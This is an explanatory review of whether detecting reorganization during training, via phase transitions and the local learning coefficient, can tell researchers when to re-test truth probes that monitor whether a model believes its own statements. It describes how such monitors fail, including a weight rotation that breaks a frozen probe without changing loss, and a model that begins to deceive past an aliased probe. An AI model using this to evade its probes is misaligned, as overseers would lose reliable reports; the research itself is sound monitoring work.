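# Detecting internal reorganization during training as a trigger for re-validating truth probes

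## Truth probes, sudden changes in training, and the proposed trigger

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and estimates whether the model represents a given statement as true. Researchers want such probes because models sometimes write things that they apparently represent as false. But researchers fit a probe to one set of weights, and further training changes those weights. A probe that passed its tests halfway through training may be wrong by the end, even though its scores look normal. One proposal is to watch the model for signs of reorganization, meaning a lasting change in how it computes or represents something, and to retest the probe whenever one appears.

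### Building and testing a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a statement of ten tokens produces about 1.3 million numbers. Studies of truth probes usually keep only one vector per layer, the one at the closing full stop. Each token's vector can use information only from that token and earlier ones, so only the last vector can include information from the whole statement.

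Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build their probes in the standard way. They run true and false statements ("The city of Paris is in France") through the model, record the activation h for each, and subtract the average activation μ. Then they fit a vector w so that

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes as close as possible to the labels. The function σ only squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The work is in w, the "truth direction": the product w · (h − μ) measures how far along that direction a statement lies.

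Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for a simpler method, which uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements as the direction. They worried that logistic regression, the fitting procedure above, can give a direction tilted away from truth when another feature of the statements lies at an oblique angle to it. Difference-in-means probes classified new data about as well as logistic regression did, and editing activations along their directions had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true.

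Linear probes predate their use on truth. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares them to the linear classifiers that neuroscientists fit to brain scans to decode what the brain represents. Alain and Bengio insisted that a probe must not influence the model, so they blocked any training signal from flowing from the probe back into the model. This prevents the probe from changing what it measures, but it also means that nothing in the model's training keeps the truth direction fixed for the probe.

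Validation means testing a probe on cases with known answers, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 4, 2 and −1, and three false statements 1, −2 and −3. Of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false statement, the true one scores higher in eight (all but −1 against 1), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards.

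A high AUROC on more statements of the same kind is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because many other properties, such as how probable the text is, can correlate with truth in any one dataset. Marks and Tegmark checked this with LLaMA-2-70B. For statements placing cities in countries, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, since the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned probability would pass on the plain statements and fail on the negated ones. So they trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, and they added a set of nonfactual texts with likely and unlikely endings.

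Current practice follows the same pattern. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted probes on 1,600 statements from four subject areas and kept only the layers where the AUROC on that training data reached 0.95. It then refitted the probes on three areas and tested them on the fourth, in rotation, before applying them to fine-tuning checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during later training. This order is sensible, but the tests only show how well the probes work on the model that was tested.

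### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the broader problem that truth probes are meant to address. In its thought experiment, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the AI, called the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good, but some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still show a diamond. Yet to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere.

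The problem is how to extract that information. Christiano and colleagues start with the obvious approach of attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on easy cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it answers hard ones honestly.

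However, two different kinds of reporter do equally well on the easy cases. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has represented about the world into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that answer. The two agree on every question where people are right, so the training loss cannot distinguish them. They give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is the case that matters. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator even gets a lower training loss, because it reproduces them.

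Better labels solve the problem only for easier cases. Christiano and colleagues considered having a person carry out the tampering and label the result, since that person knows what an onlooker would miss. A reporter could still match those labels by making the best possible inference in human terms, but it would then fail on any tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

If the model already represents something like "people would accept this", a linear probe trained on human labels may settle on that feature. This can happen even though a probe is much simpler than the reporter in the vault, and a single direction can hardly simulate a person. A probe or any other reporter is *faithful* if its answer follows what the model itself represents as true, including where people cannot check.

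The worry that reporters could go wrong as a model changes came up early, in the contest that followed the report. Several entrants proposed training a chain of reporters for increasingly strong predictors, each reporter only a small adjustment of the one before. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* likened this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. Its counterexample was a predictor that develops a second, fundamentally different way of predicting the world. The new mode carries very little weight at first, but a direct translator still needs a whole new translation for it. If simulating a human is simpler, training will add that instead. The reporter is then honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and misleading about the rest.

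In that story, the predictor can change smoothly throughout while the minimum complexity of an honest reporter jumps. A detector for abrupt changes in the predictor might therefore not be triggered.

### Induction heads and grokking

Two examples of sudden change recur in this literature. The first is the formation of *induction heads*. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and an induction head does this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. If a story introduces "Katya Orlov" and the word "Katya" appears again many pages later, the head finds the first "Katya" and raises the probability of "Orlov". This takes two heads in different layers. One marks each token with the token before it, and a later one searches for a position whose mark matches the current token, so the search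 cannot work until the marking does. A course page from Bau Lab, an interpretability group, credits Olsson and colleagues (2022) with finding that induction heads form suddenly during training, and contrasts such composed circuits with simple features, which emerge gradually.

*Grokking* is sudden generalization long after a network has fitted its training data. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. A small network learns the answers to the sums in its training set but does badly on all others. If training continues, the network shows no apparent improvement for a long time, then starts getting the unseen sums right. This is a problem for anyone relying on a probe, because the training loss is already low before the change and gives little hint of it. The inside of the network may also change more gradually than its test performance,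 since a general solution can build up slowly until it is strong enough to affect the answers.

### The proposal as a chain of claims

Using such events to decide when to test a truth probe again depends on four claims:

1. The reorganizations that matter happen suddenly.
2. An observer can detect them from measurements on the model.
3. They are the moments at which truth probes fail.
4. Testing the probe again at that moment reveals the failure.

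All four have to hold for the trigger to catch a failure. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the trigger would catch about two-thirds of failures (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

A simpler rule is to retest the probe whenever the weights change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) recommends roughly this for finished models that are later fine-tuned, where it makes sense because the owner knows when a fine-tuning run happens. During the original training, the weights change at every step, so we need a way to choose which steps to test, and a detector would be useful for this.

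The case for watching transitions goes back to *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a LessWrong post that launched a research agenda. They proposed studying how structure forms in networks one phase transition at a time. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in these transitions to organize the field around them, and they listed testing it among their immediate priorities. Their practical aim was close to that of the proposed trigger. They wanted to detect when structural changes happen so that researchers using evaluation pipelines and interpretability tools would know "when and where to look".

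John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, thought the case was stronger than presented and gave a sharper argument in the comments. Within a phase, Wentworth wrote, things change slowly and continuously, so observers have plenty of warning and can extrapolate where behavior is heading. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so transitions are what safety work most needs to detect. Wentworth called this version of the argument "hand-wavy".

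This is a good argument for paying attention to transitions, but a weaker one for testing probes *only* at transitions, because it assumes that someone keeps measuring between them. If a probe's error grows a little each week, someone who tests it weekly can easily extrapolate the trend. If the probe is tested only after an alarm, slow decay goes unnoticed too.

Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether one could look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, replied that training and test performance are lagging indicators. In the team's limited experience, a measure from singular learning theory (a close relative of the local learning coefficient, which the next section explains) revealed a transition under way earlier than performance did. Murfet did not know whether this was early enough to catch structure as it starts to form.

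Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways in which their agenda could fail, and two of these would make the trigger fail too. Transitions might be too rare, with induction heads a special case and almost everything else developing gradually. Or they might be so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest, and the trigger would fire constantly. They also worried that transitions might involve most of the network at once, or be too isolated from one another to help explain the final model. These last two problems matter for explaining a network, but they wouldn't stop someone from using transitions to decide when to run a test.

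### Three ways for a probe to fail

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that developers often train an activation monitor once and keep it fixed while the model changes. A frozen probe can fail in three ways, each of which leaves different traces.

**The direction moves.** If true and false statements were one unit apart along the probe's direction, and further training rotates that gap by an angle θ, the gap along the frozen probe's direction becomes cos θ. It is halved at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, and beyond 90 degrees the probe labels true statements false. The information is still in the model, and a refitted probe would find it. Duan calls this drift, as opposed to erasure, and reports that it is often the reason fine-tuning degrades a monitor. The frozen probe's AUROC on labelled statements will usually reveal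 it.

**Scores can shift across the threshold.** If the probe accepts any statement that scores above 0, it accepts two of the three true statements and one of the three false ones from the earlier example. If training then adds 2.5 to every score, the ranking stays the same and the AUROC is still 8/9, but the probe now accepts all three true statements and two of the three false ones. A re-validation that reports only AUROC will miss this change. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) centers on the distinction between ranking and performance at a chosen threshold, for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures the shift by running the same prompts before and after an update.

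**The probe tracks something other than truth.** Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. They attribute this to the early layers mostly encoding whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, with a direction for truth itself taking over by the middle layers. The probes had this flaw when they were fitted, and the model's weights did not change during the experiment, so a detector of reorganization would have missed it.

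Training can also turn a probe's harmless confusion into a harmful one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses a task in which a model has to take account of a hidden fact and then give an answer that depends on its assigned role. When the role calls for honesty, the fact and the answer coincide, so a probe fitted only on such cases could have learned either one. The paper's term for this is "perfect aliasing". A probe that has learned the answer will look faithful until the model starts to deceive. Re-validation can catch this if it includes cases where the fact and the answer differ and somebody knows the fact. It can't catch the human simulator in the vault example, which fails only where nobody knows the fact.

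## What singular learning theory predicts, and what it cannot see

The first claim behind the trigger was that important reorganizations happen suddenly. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, gives a reason to expect this. It deals with *singular* models, such as neural networks, which are roughly those in which many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. A straight line fitted to data points is not singular, because each combination of slope and intercept gives a different line.

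According to Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, the plausible parameter values of a non-singular ("regular") model narrow smoothly around one answer as data comes in. In a singular model, quite different solutions can be plausible at the same time, and the most plausible one can change abruptly.

### Why the favored solution can switch

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. After n samples, the learner multiplies the starting probability of each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss per sample, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A region of similar settings, here called a solution, can hold a lot of probability because its loss is low or because it contains many settings that do almost as well as its best one.

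Room counts in a particular way. After n samples, settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the region's best have lost nearly all their probability. What remains is the volume of settings within about 1/n of the best, and for large n this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−λ). The number λ is the solution's learning coefficient. So the solution's share of the probability is proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The negative logarithm of this is the *free energy*:

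F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most probability. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second much more slowly, so a crude solution can be the most probable when data is scarce, then become less probable than an accurate but complicated one as data grows.

Suppose solution A has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and solution B has L = 0.05 and λ = 50. At 1,000 samples, A's free energy is about 169 and B's is about 395, so A is strongly favored. At 10,000 samples, A's is about 1,092 and B's is about 961, so B is favored. The two free energies are equal when 0.05n = 40 log n, at about n = 7,100.

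The switch is sudden because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 7,000 samples the odds are about 63 to 1 in favor of A, and at 7,200 they are about 113 to 1 in favor of B. Less than 3% more data switches the favored solution from A to B, although neither solution has changed.

The formula omits some smaller terms that can shift the crossing. If they gave A a constant advantage of 10, B would overtake A at about 7,320 samples instead. Such terms can matter a lot with small datasets, so it was worth checking whether the switch happens where the theory predicts.

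Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* for a tiny network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its solutions look like regular polygons, with one corner for each feature it keeps. The pentagon drops a feature and has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7. The hexagon keeps all six, with a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The free-energy formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues drew weights from the Bayesian learner's distribution, using ten datasets at each sample size, and found the switch between 600 and 700 samples. This agrees well with the prediction, though the network is very small.

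### Defining and estimating the learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ for a single set of trained weights w\*, which must be a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w\*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra factor that is a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

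Two losses with two weights each show the difference. The loss w₁² + w₂² is a round bowl, where halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and halving ε removes only about 16% of the area, because λ = 1/4. The second minimum is more *degenerate*, meaning there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon therefore raises λ by 3/2, because it pins down three parameters that were free before.

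Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights and record how much the loss rises. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w\*)), with β = 1/log n,

where E[L(w)] is the average loss over settings drawn at random from the neighborhood of w\*, with low-loss settings more likely. The drawing uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

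1. Start at the checkpoint w\* and record its loss.
2. Take a random batch of training examples and compute the gradient of the loss on it.
3. Change the weights by (s/2) · [−nβ · gradient + γ(w\* − w)], plus Gaussian noise of variance s. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the second term pulls them back towards w\*, and the noise keeps them moving.
4. Record the loss on the batch, then repeat steps 2 to 4, usually thousands of times.
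5. Discard the losses from before the readings leveled off, average the rest, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply by nβ.

For solution B at 10,000 samples, nβ is about 1,086. If the disturbed weights had an average loss of 0.096 and the checkpoint had a loss of 0.05, the estimate would be 1,086 × 0.046, or about 50.

The user has to choose the step size s, the strength γ of the pull back to w\*, the batch size, the number of steps, and how many early readings to discard. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't move far enough and the estimate comes out low. If it is too large, the estimate comes out high or the numbers overflow. When γ is large, the pull outweighs the loss. When it is small, the weights can move to a point with lower loss than w\*, which makes the estimate negative. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*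 (2025) recommends sampling a region large enough to capture the minimum's volume without including other minima nearby.

A negative estimate can also mean that w\* was not near a minimum. This makes the estimate harder to use as a trigger, which would have to work on checkpoints from the middle of training, when the loss is still falling.

Estimating the LLC also takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 images. They estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps, and each estimate took 3,000 sampling steps on batches of 2,048. The estimates therefore processed about twelve times as many images as the training did. A developer could estimate the LLC less often, but would then learn of a change later. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different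 measure of volume, partly because this sampler takes so long to settle and partly because the pull towards w\* is ad hoc.

The estimates were close to the true values for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients. Nobody knows the true values for large transformers, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked the estimates independently by comparing them with how hard the models were to compress. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. When the weights were compressed by storing them with fewer bits, the relationship was close to a straight line over much of training. This makes explanations such as pure sampling error unlikely, but it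 doesn't show whether an estimate of 50 should be 40.

For a trigger, the change in the measure between checkpoints matters more than its absolute value. Lau and colleagues also use the measure to make comparisons, keeping the sampler settings the same across estimates.

### Two meanings of "phase transition"

Chen and colleagues distinguish two events that are both often called phase transitions. In a *Bayesian* transition, the preferred solution changes as the sample size passes a critical value, as in the worked example. This is a phase transition in the strict sense used in physics. In a *dynamical* transition, the weights stay for a while near one point where the gradient is zero, then move near another during the same training run. People also use "phase transition" more loosely for any loss curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again.

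An S-shaped curve does not establish a transition in the strict sense, because gradient descent can produce one without any change in which solution is best. Suppose a model multiplies two weights, a and b, and the product should be 1. With the loss ½(1 − ab)² and equal, tiny starting values, gradient descent in very small steps makes the product p = ab follow

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p),

which is the equation of the S-shaped logistic curve. Starting from p = 0.0001, the product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The data stays the same throughout. Each weight learns slowly at first because it is of little use until the other has grown. Induction heads also need two parts that are of little use alone, so their sudden appearance might have the same explanation.

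The more serious objection is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent. In the theory, a transition occurs as the sample size n grows. In a training run, the weights change over time, often with a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues write that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. In their own example, the transition from pentagon to hexagon was clear in the Bayesian learner, but they never saw it in training.

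Grokking shows that singular learning theory can predict which solution is favored without predicting when a network will reach it. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, treat grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, so their free energies differ mainly by the difference in λ times log n. If λ were 50 for the memorizing solution and 10 for the generalizing one, then with 10,000 samples the free energies would differ by about 368, and the Bayesian learner would overwhelmingly favor the generalizing solution. Yet a network trained on those same samples can stay with the memorizing solution for a very long time. Cullen and colleagues treat the timing as a separate question about optimization, but timing is most of what we want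 to know for a trigger.

Defenders of the approach can reasonably reply that they treat the Bayesian learner as an idealization and test its predictions on networks trained in the usual way. Lee and colleagues state this as an explicit recipe. Chen and colleagues conjecture that Bayesian transitions underlie the dynamical transitions in training, though a Bayesian transition need not produce a dynamical one. The conjecture mainly requires λ to rise as the loss falls, which researchers can check. λ did rise in the transitions they observed in the toy network, and their fuller analysis supported the conjecture for all but two of these transitions, where it was inconclusive.

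There is also some evidence from interventions. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the Bayesian theory to work out which tokens in the training data were most closely tied to the induction circuit of a small language model. Giving more weight to those tokens made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Wang and Murfet still call the match between gradient descent and the Bayesian learner a hypothesis rather than a theorem. That seems right to me as a description of the evidence: 

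the results justify trying the LLC on real training runs, but a jump in it does not prove that a strict phase transition has taken place.

### A rotation that breaks only the probe

Even if the theory described gradient descent perfectly, a truth probe could fail without any change in the LLC, because transformers have a symmetry. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to, and truth probes usually read this vector too. If someone rotates the stream and makes matching changes to the weights that read from and write to it, the model behaves exactly as before.

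Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that the vectors in a model's residual stream can be rotated without changing its predictions, and use this to compress models. They multiply the embedding matrix by a rotation matrix Q, so that every token's vector starts out rotated. They multiply each block's input weights by the inverse of Q, which undoes the rotation when the block reads the stream, and its output weights by Q, so that whatever the block adds is rotated to match. Applying the inverse at the output layer restores the original predictions. The rescaling between blocks is unaffected because it depends on each vector's length, which rotation doesn't change.

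A two-dimensional example shows what happens to the probe. Suppose a statement's activation is (3, 0), the next layer's weights are (2, 1), and the probe's direction is (1, 0). The layer receives 6 and the probe's score is 3. Rotating the stream by 90 degrees changes the activation to (0, 3). The layer's weights adjust to (−1, 2), so it still receives 6, but the frozen probe's direction is still (1, 0), so its score drops to 0.

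The theorem applies to transformers that normalize their vectors with RMSNorm, which only rescales them. Many versions also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next layer's weights can absorb these factors. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so Ashkboos and colleagues first convert such models to RMSNorm.

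The outputs are identical on every input, so the loss is too. The LLC is also unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of variables that preserves the loss can alter it, and a rotation is an especially simple case because it preserves all distances and volumes among the weights. The sampler's noise and its pull towards w\* depend only on distances, so the estimated LLC also stays the same, apart from sampling error.

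The LLC, a measure of degeneracy, depends on how many degenerate directions there are, not on where the network sits along them, so movement along one leaves it unchanged. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) works out a related symmetry inside attention heads. In the simplest case, a head whose internal vectors have k numbers has k² free directions, which together lower the LLC by k²/2 wherever the weights lie along them.

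The damage to a probe is easy to calculate. Suppose that the scores of true and false statements have unit noise and that their averages are 3 apart. The difference between a random true score and a random false one then has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the noise is the same in every direction, a rotation that turns the truth direction by θ changes only the separation, to 3 cos θ:

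| Rotation of the truth direction | Separation along the frozen probe | AUROC of the frozen probe | AUROC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 120° | −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation would almost always turn the truth direction by close to 90 degrees and reduce the frozen probe to about chance accuracy.

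So a detector that relies on outputs, loss or the LLC would miss such a rotation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) points out that these rotations generally go undetected for this reason. But a developer who had kept the old activations for a few hundred statements could rerun those statements, compare the vectors, and notice the rotation at once.

### A change in the LLC that leaves the probe alone

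A change in the LLC can also be a false alarm, because the LLC depends on the data as well as the weights. Wang and Murfet stress that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum. Suppose a developer switches from web pages to computer code partway through training and estimates the LLC at the same checkpoint on both kinds of data. The two estimates can differ even though the weights are the same, and so are the activations and probe scores for any given input.

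Real learning could also cause a false alarm. A model might learn to match brackets using directions in the residual stream that are perpendicular to the truth direction, and its LLC could rise while the probe kept working. An unnecessary re-validation uses some computing time, which is a much smaller problem than a missed failure, unless there are so many alarms that people start ignoring them.

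These examples show only what is possible, and there is reason to doubt that training often produces a pure rotation. The loss is constant along such a rotation, so its gradient has no component in that direction on any batch of data, and plain gradient descent doesn't push the weights that way. The Adam optimizer, which rescales the update to each weight separately, can introduce such a push. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) note in *ARO* that Adam-family optimizers have dominated the training of frontier models. Ordinary learning can also turn the truth direction while changing the outputs and the loss, and only measurements on real checkpoints can show how far.

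## Transitions found by looking back over finished runs

Most of what researchers know about reorganization comes from finished runs. They measure something on each saved checkpoint and look for the point where it changed. This gives good evidence about whether the change was sudden, but weaker evidence that it could have been detected during the run. The researchers already know how the run ended and can choose what to measure accordingly.

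### The induction window

In the best-known case, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats (natural-log units). By about 5 billion tokens it was lower by roughly 0.4, and the difference stayed there for the rest of training. At that level, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early in it.

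Induction heads formed in the same window. To find them, Olsson and colleagues gave the models a sequence of random tokens twice and scored each head on how much it attended, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current one the first time. One-layer models, where no head can use another's output, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. In deeper models, the change left a bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. It also made some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

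Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An attention head works by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier position. They replaced the key at position j with a mixture,

k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. They called this a "smeared key". In the "Katya Orlov" example, the key at "Orlov" now contains part of the key for "Katya", so a head searching for "Katya" can find "Orlov" without an earlier head to mark it. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than before.

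The case is strong for small models but weaker for large ones. In large models, the new architecture made less difference, and Olsson and colleagues had data from only 15 points in training, so a coincidence would be less surprising. They also note that a more general development, such as learning to combine layers at all, might produce both induction heads and other improvements.

The formation of induction heads is visible in the loss, so a special detector adds little. It also happens 1–2% of the way through a large model's training, so a developer who first validates a truth probe after that will not encounter it. This transition shows that sudden reorganizations happen, but a re-validation trigger has to catch later ones, which may be harder to detect.

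### Stages in the LLC curve

Finding induction heads this way required knowing what they do. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried a method that requires no such knowledge. They estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers, and used the flat parts of the curve to divide training into stages:

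1. Estimate the LLC at each saved checkpoint, using the same random noise every time.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates.
3. Compute its slope against the logarithm of training time.
4. Mark a boundary where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is below a chosen tolerance.

The idea is that the LLC is flat while a model sits near one solution, and rises or falls while it moves to another.

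One of the transformers was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was trained to predict the next output of a hidden linear rule from examples of its inputs and outputs. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for changes in structure and behavior that matched the stages.

| Model and stage | Training steps | What changed | Is the end of the stage clearly visible in the loss? |
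|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one | No |
| Language, 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts using position | No |
| Language, 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop | No |
| Language, 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves | No |
| Regression, 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples | Yes |
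| Regression, 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples | Yes |
| Regression, 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many final normalization weights go to zero | No |
| Regression, 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers | No |

Each model also had a fifth stage, in which no significant change was found. Standard curvature measures were worse than the LLC at detecting the boundaries between stages, missing three of the four in the regression model.

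The late regression stages are the most interesting for probes. The model kept improving on typical inputs while its normalization weights collapsed, until its prediction was read from only a few directions in the residual stream. A change like that could easily break a probe on the residual stream without showing up in the loss. But this model handles only numbers, so it has no truth direction to test this on.

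Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes that fitted them. Each stage covers a long stretch of training, in which something is likely to change wherever the boundaries fall. The match between stages and structures would be more convincing if randomly placed boundaries were shown to fit the known structures less well. In its favor, the stages were repeatable across five training runs with different random seeds. The language model's first four stages and all five of the regression model's stages appeared every time, though the language model's last stage split further in three of the five runs.

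The boundaries also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much smoothing the analyst applies, whether time is on a logarithmic scale, and how much change still counts as flat. Sampler settings that work well at the end of training can make the estimates diverge earlier on. Estimating the full curve for the 3-million-parameter language model took around 200 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. For the additional runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer samples and needed about two hours per run on Google's TPU chips.

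This method would be harder to use during training than afterwards. Suppose the latest estimates are 40, 46, 48 and 48. The curve may have reached a plateau or may only have paused because of noise, and a developer would need later checkpoints to tell which. A plateau can also come before the change that matters. A developer who retested a probe at step 6,500, where the language model's LLC was flat, would be testing the model before its induction circuit had formed. The probe might pass and then fail 10,000 steps later. A plateau detector would therefore have to schedule the test for the end of the next change.

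Even the start of a change is hard to date. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began reading from and writing to shared directions during the second stage, before Hoogland and colleagues could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

### Features that change while performance does not

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found similar hidden preparation in models learning tasks such as addition and multiplication. Linear probes could read some of the features needed for the task while the loss was still flat or falling slowly, before its rapid drop. Many of these "quiet features" were harder to read in models trained with larger computing budgets, beyond the drop. That comparison is between separate training runs, so it doesn't follow one model as it loses a feature. But it suggests that a model can replace the representation a probe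 relies on while getting better at the task.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and related methods to follow individual features through a single run. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each dictionary entry is called a feature. Fitting a separate dictionary to each checkpoint makes features hard to track, because feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular connection to feature 12 in the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adds that matching features across dictionaries afterwards is error-prone, since dictionaries fitted with different random seeds contain partly different features.

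A *crosscoder* avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. It converts the activations for a token at all the checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths f, and reconstructs the activation at each checkpoint c as

x̂(c) = W(c) · f + b(c).

Feature 12 therefore has one strength for each token but a separate direction, a column of W(c), at each checkpoint. If that column's norm is close to zero at an early checkpoint and large at a late one, the feature emerged between them.

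Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of three open models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose grammatically correct words, such as a verb that agrees with its subject, and compared its importance across checkpoints. Pythia-1B scored above 90% on this task after 4 billion tokens and stayed at about the same accuracy until training ended at 286 billion, but its features changed over that period. In a comparison of the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, one feature that detects prepositions had 99% of its measured importance at the last checkpoint. Early features often responded to particular word fragments, while later ones more often responded to grammatical categories. The feature descriptions involve some human judgment, and the importance scores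 are gradient-based approximations.

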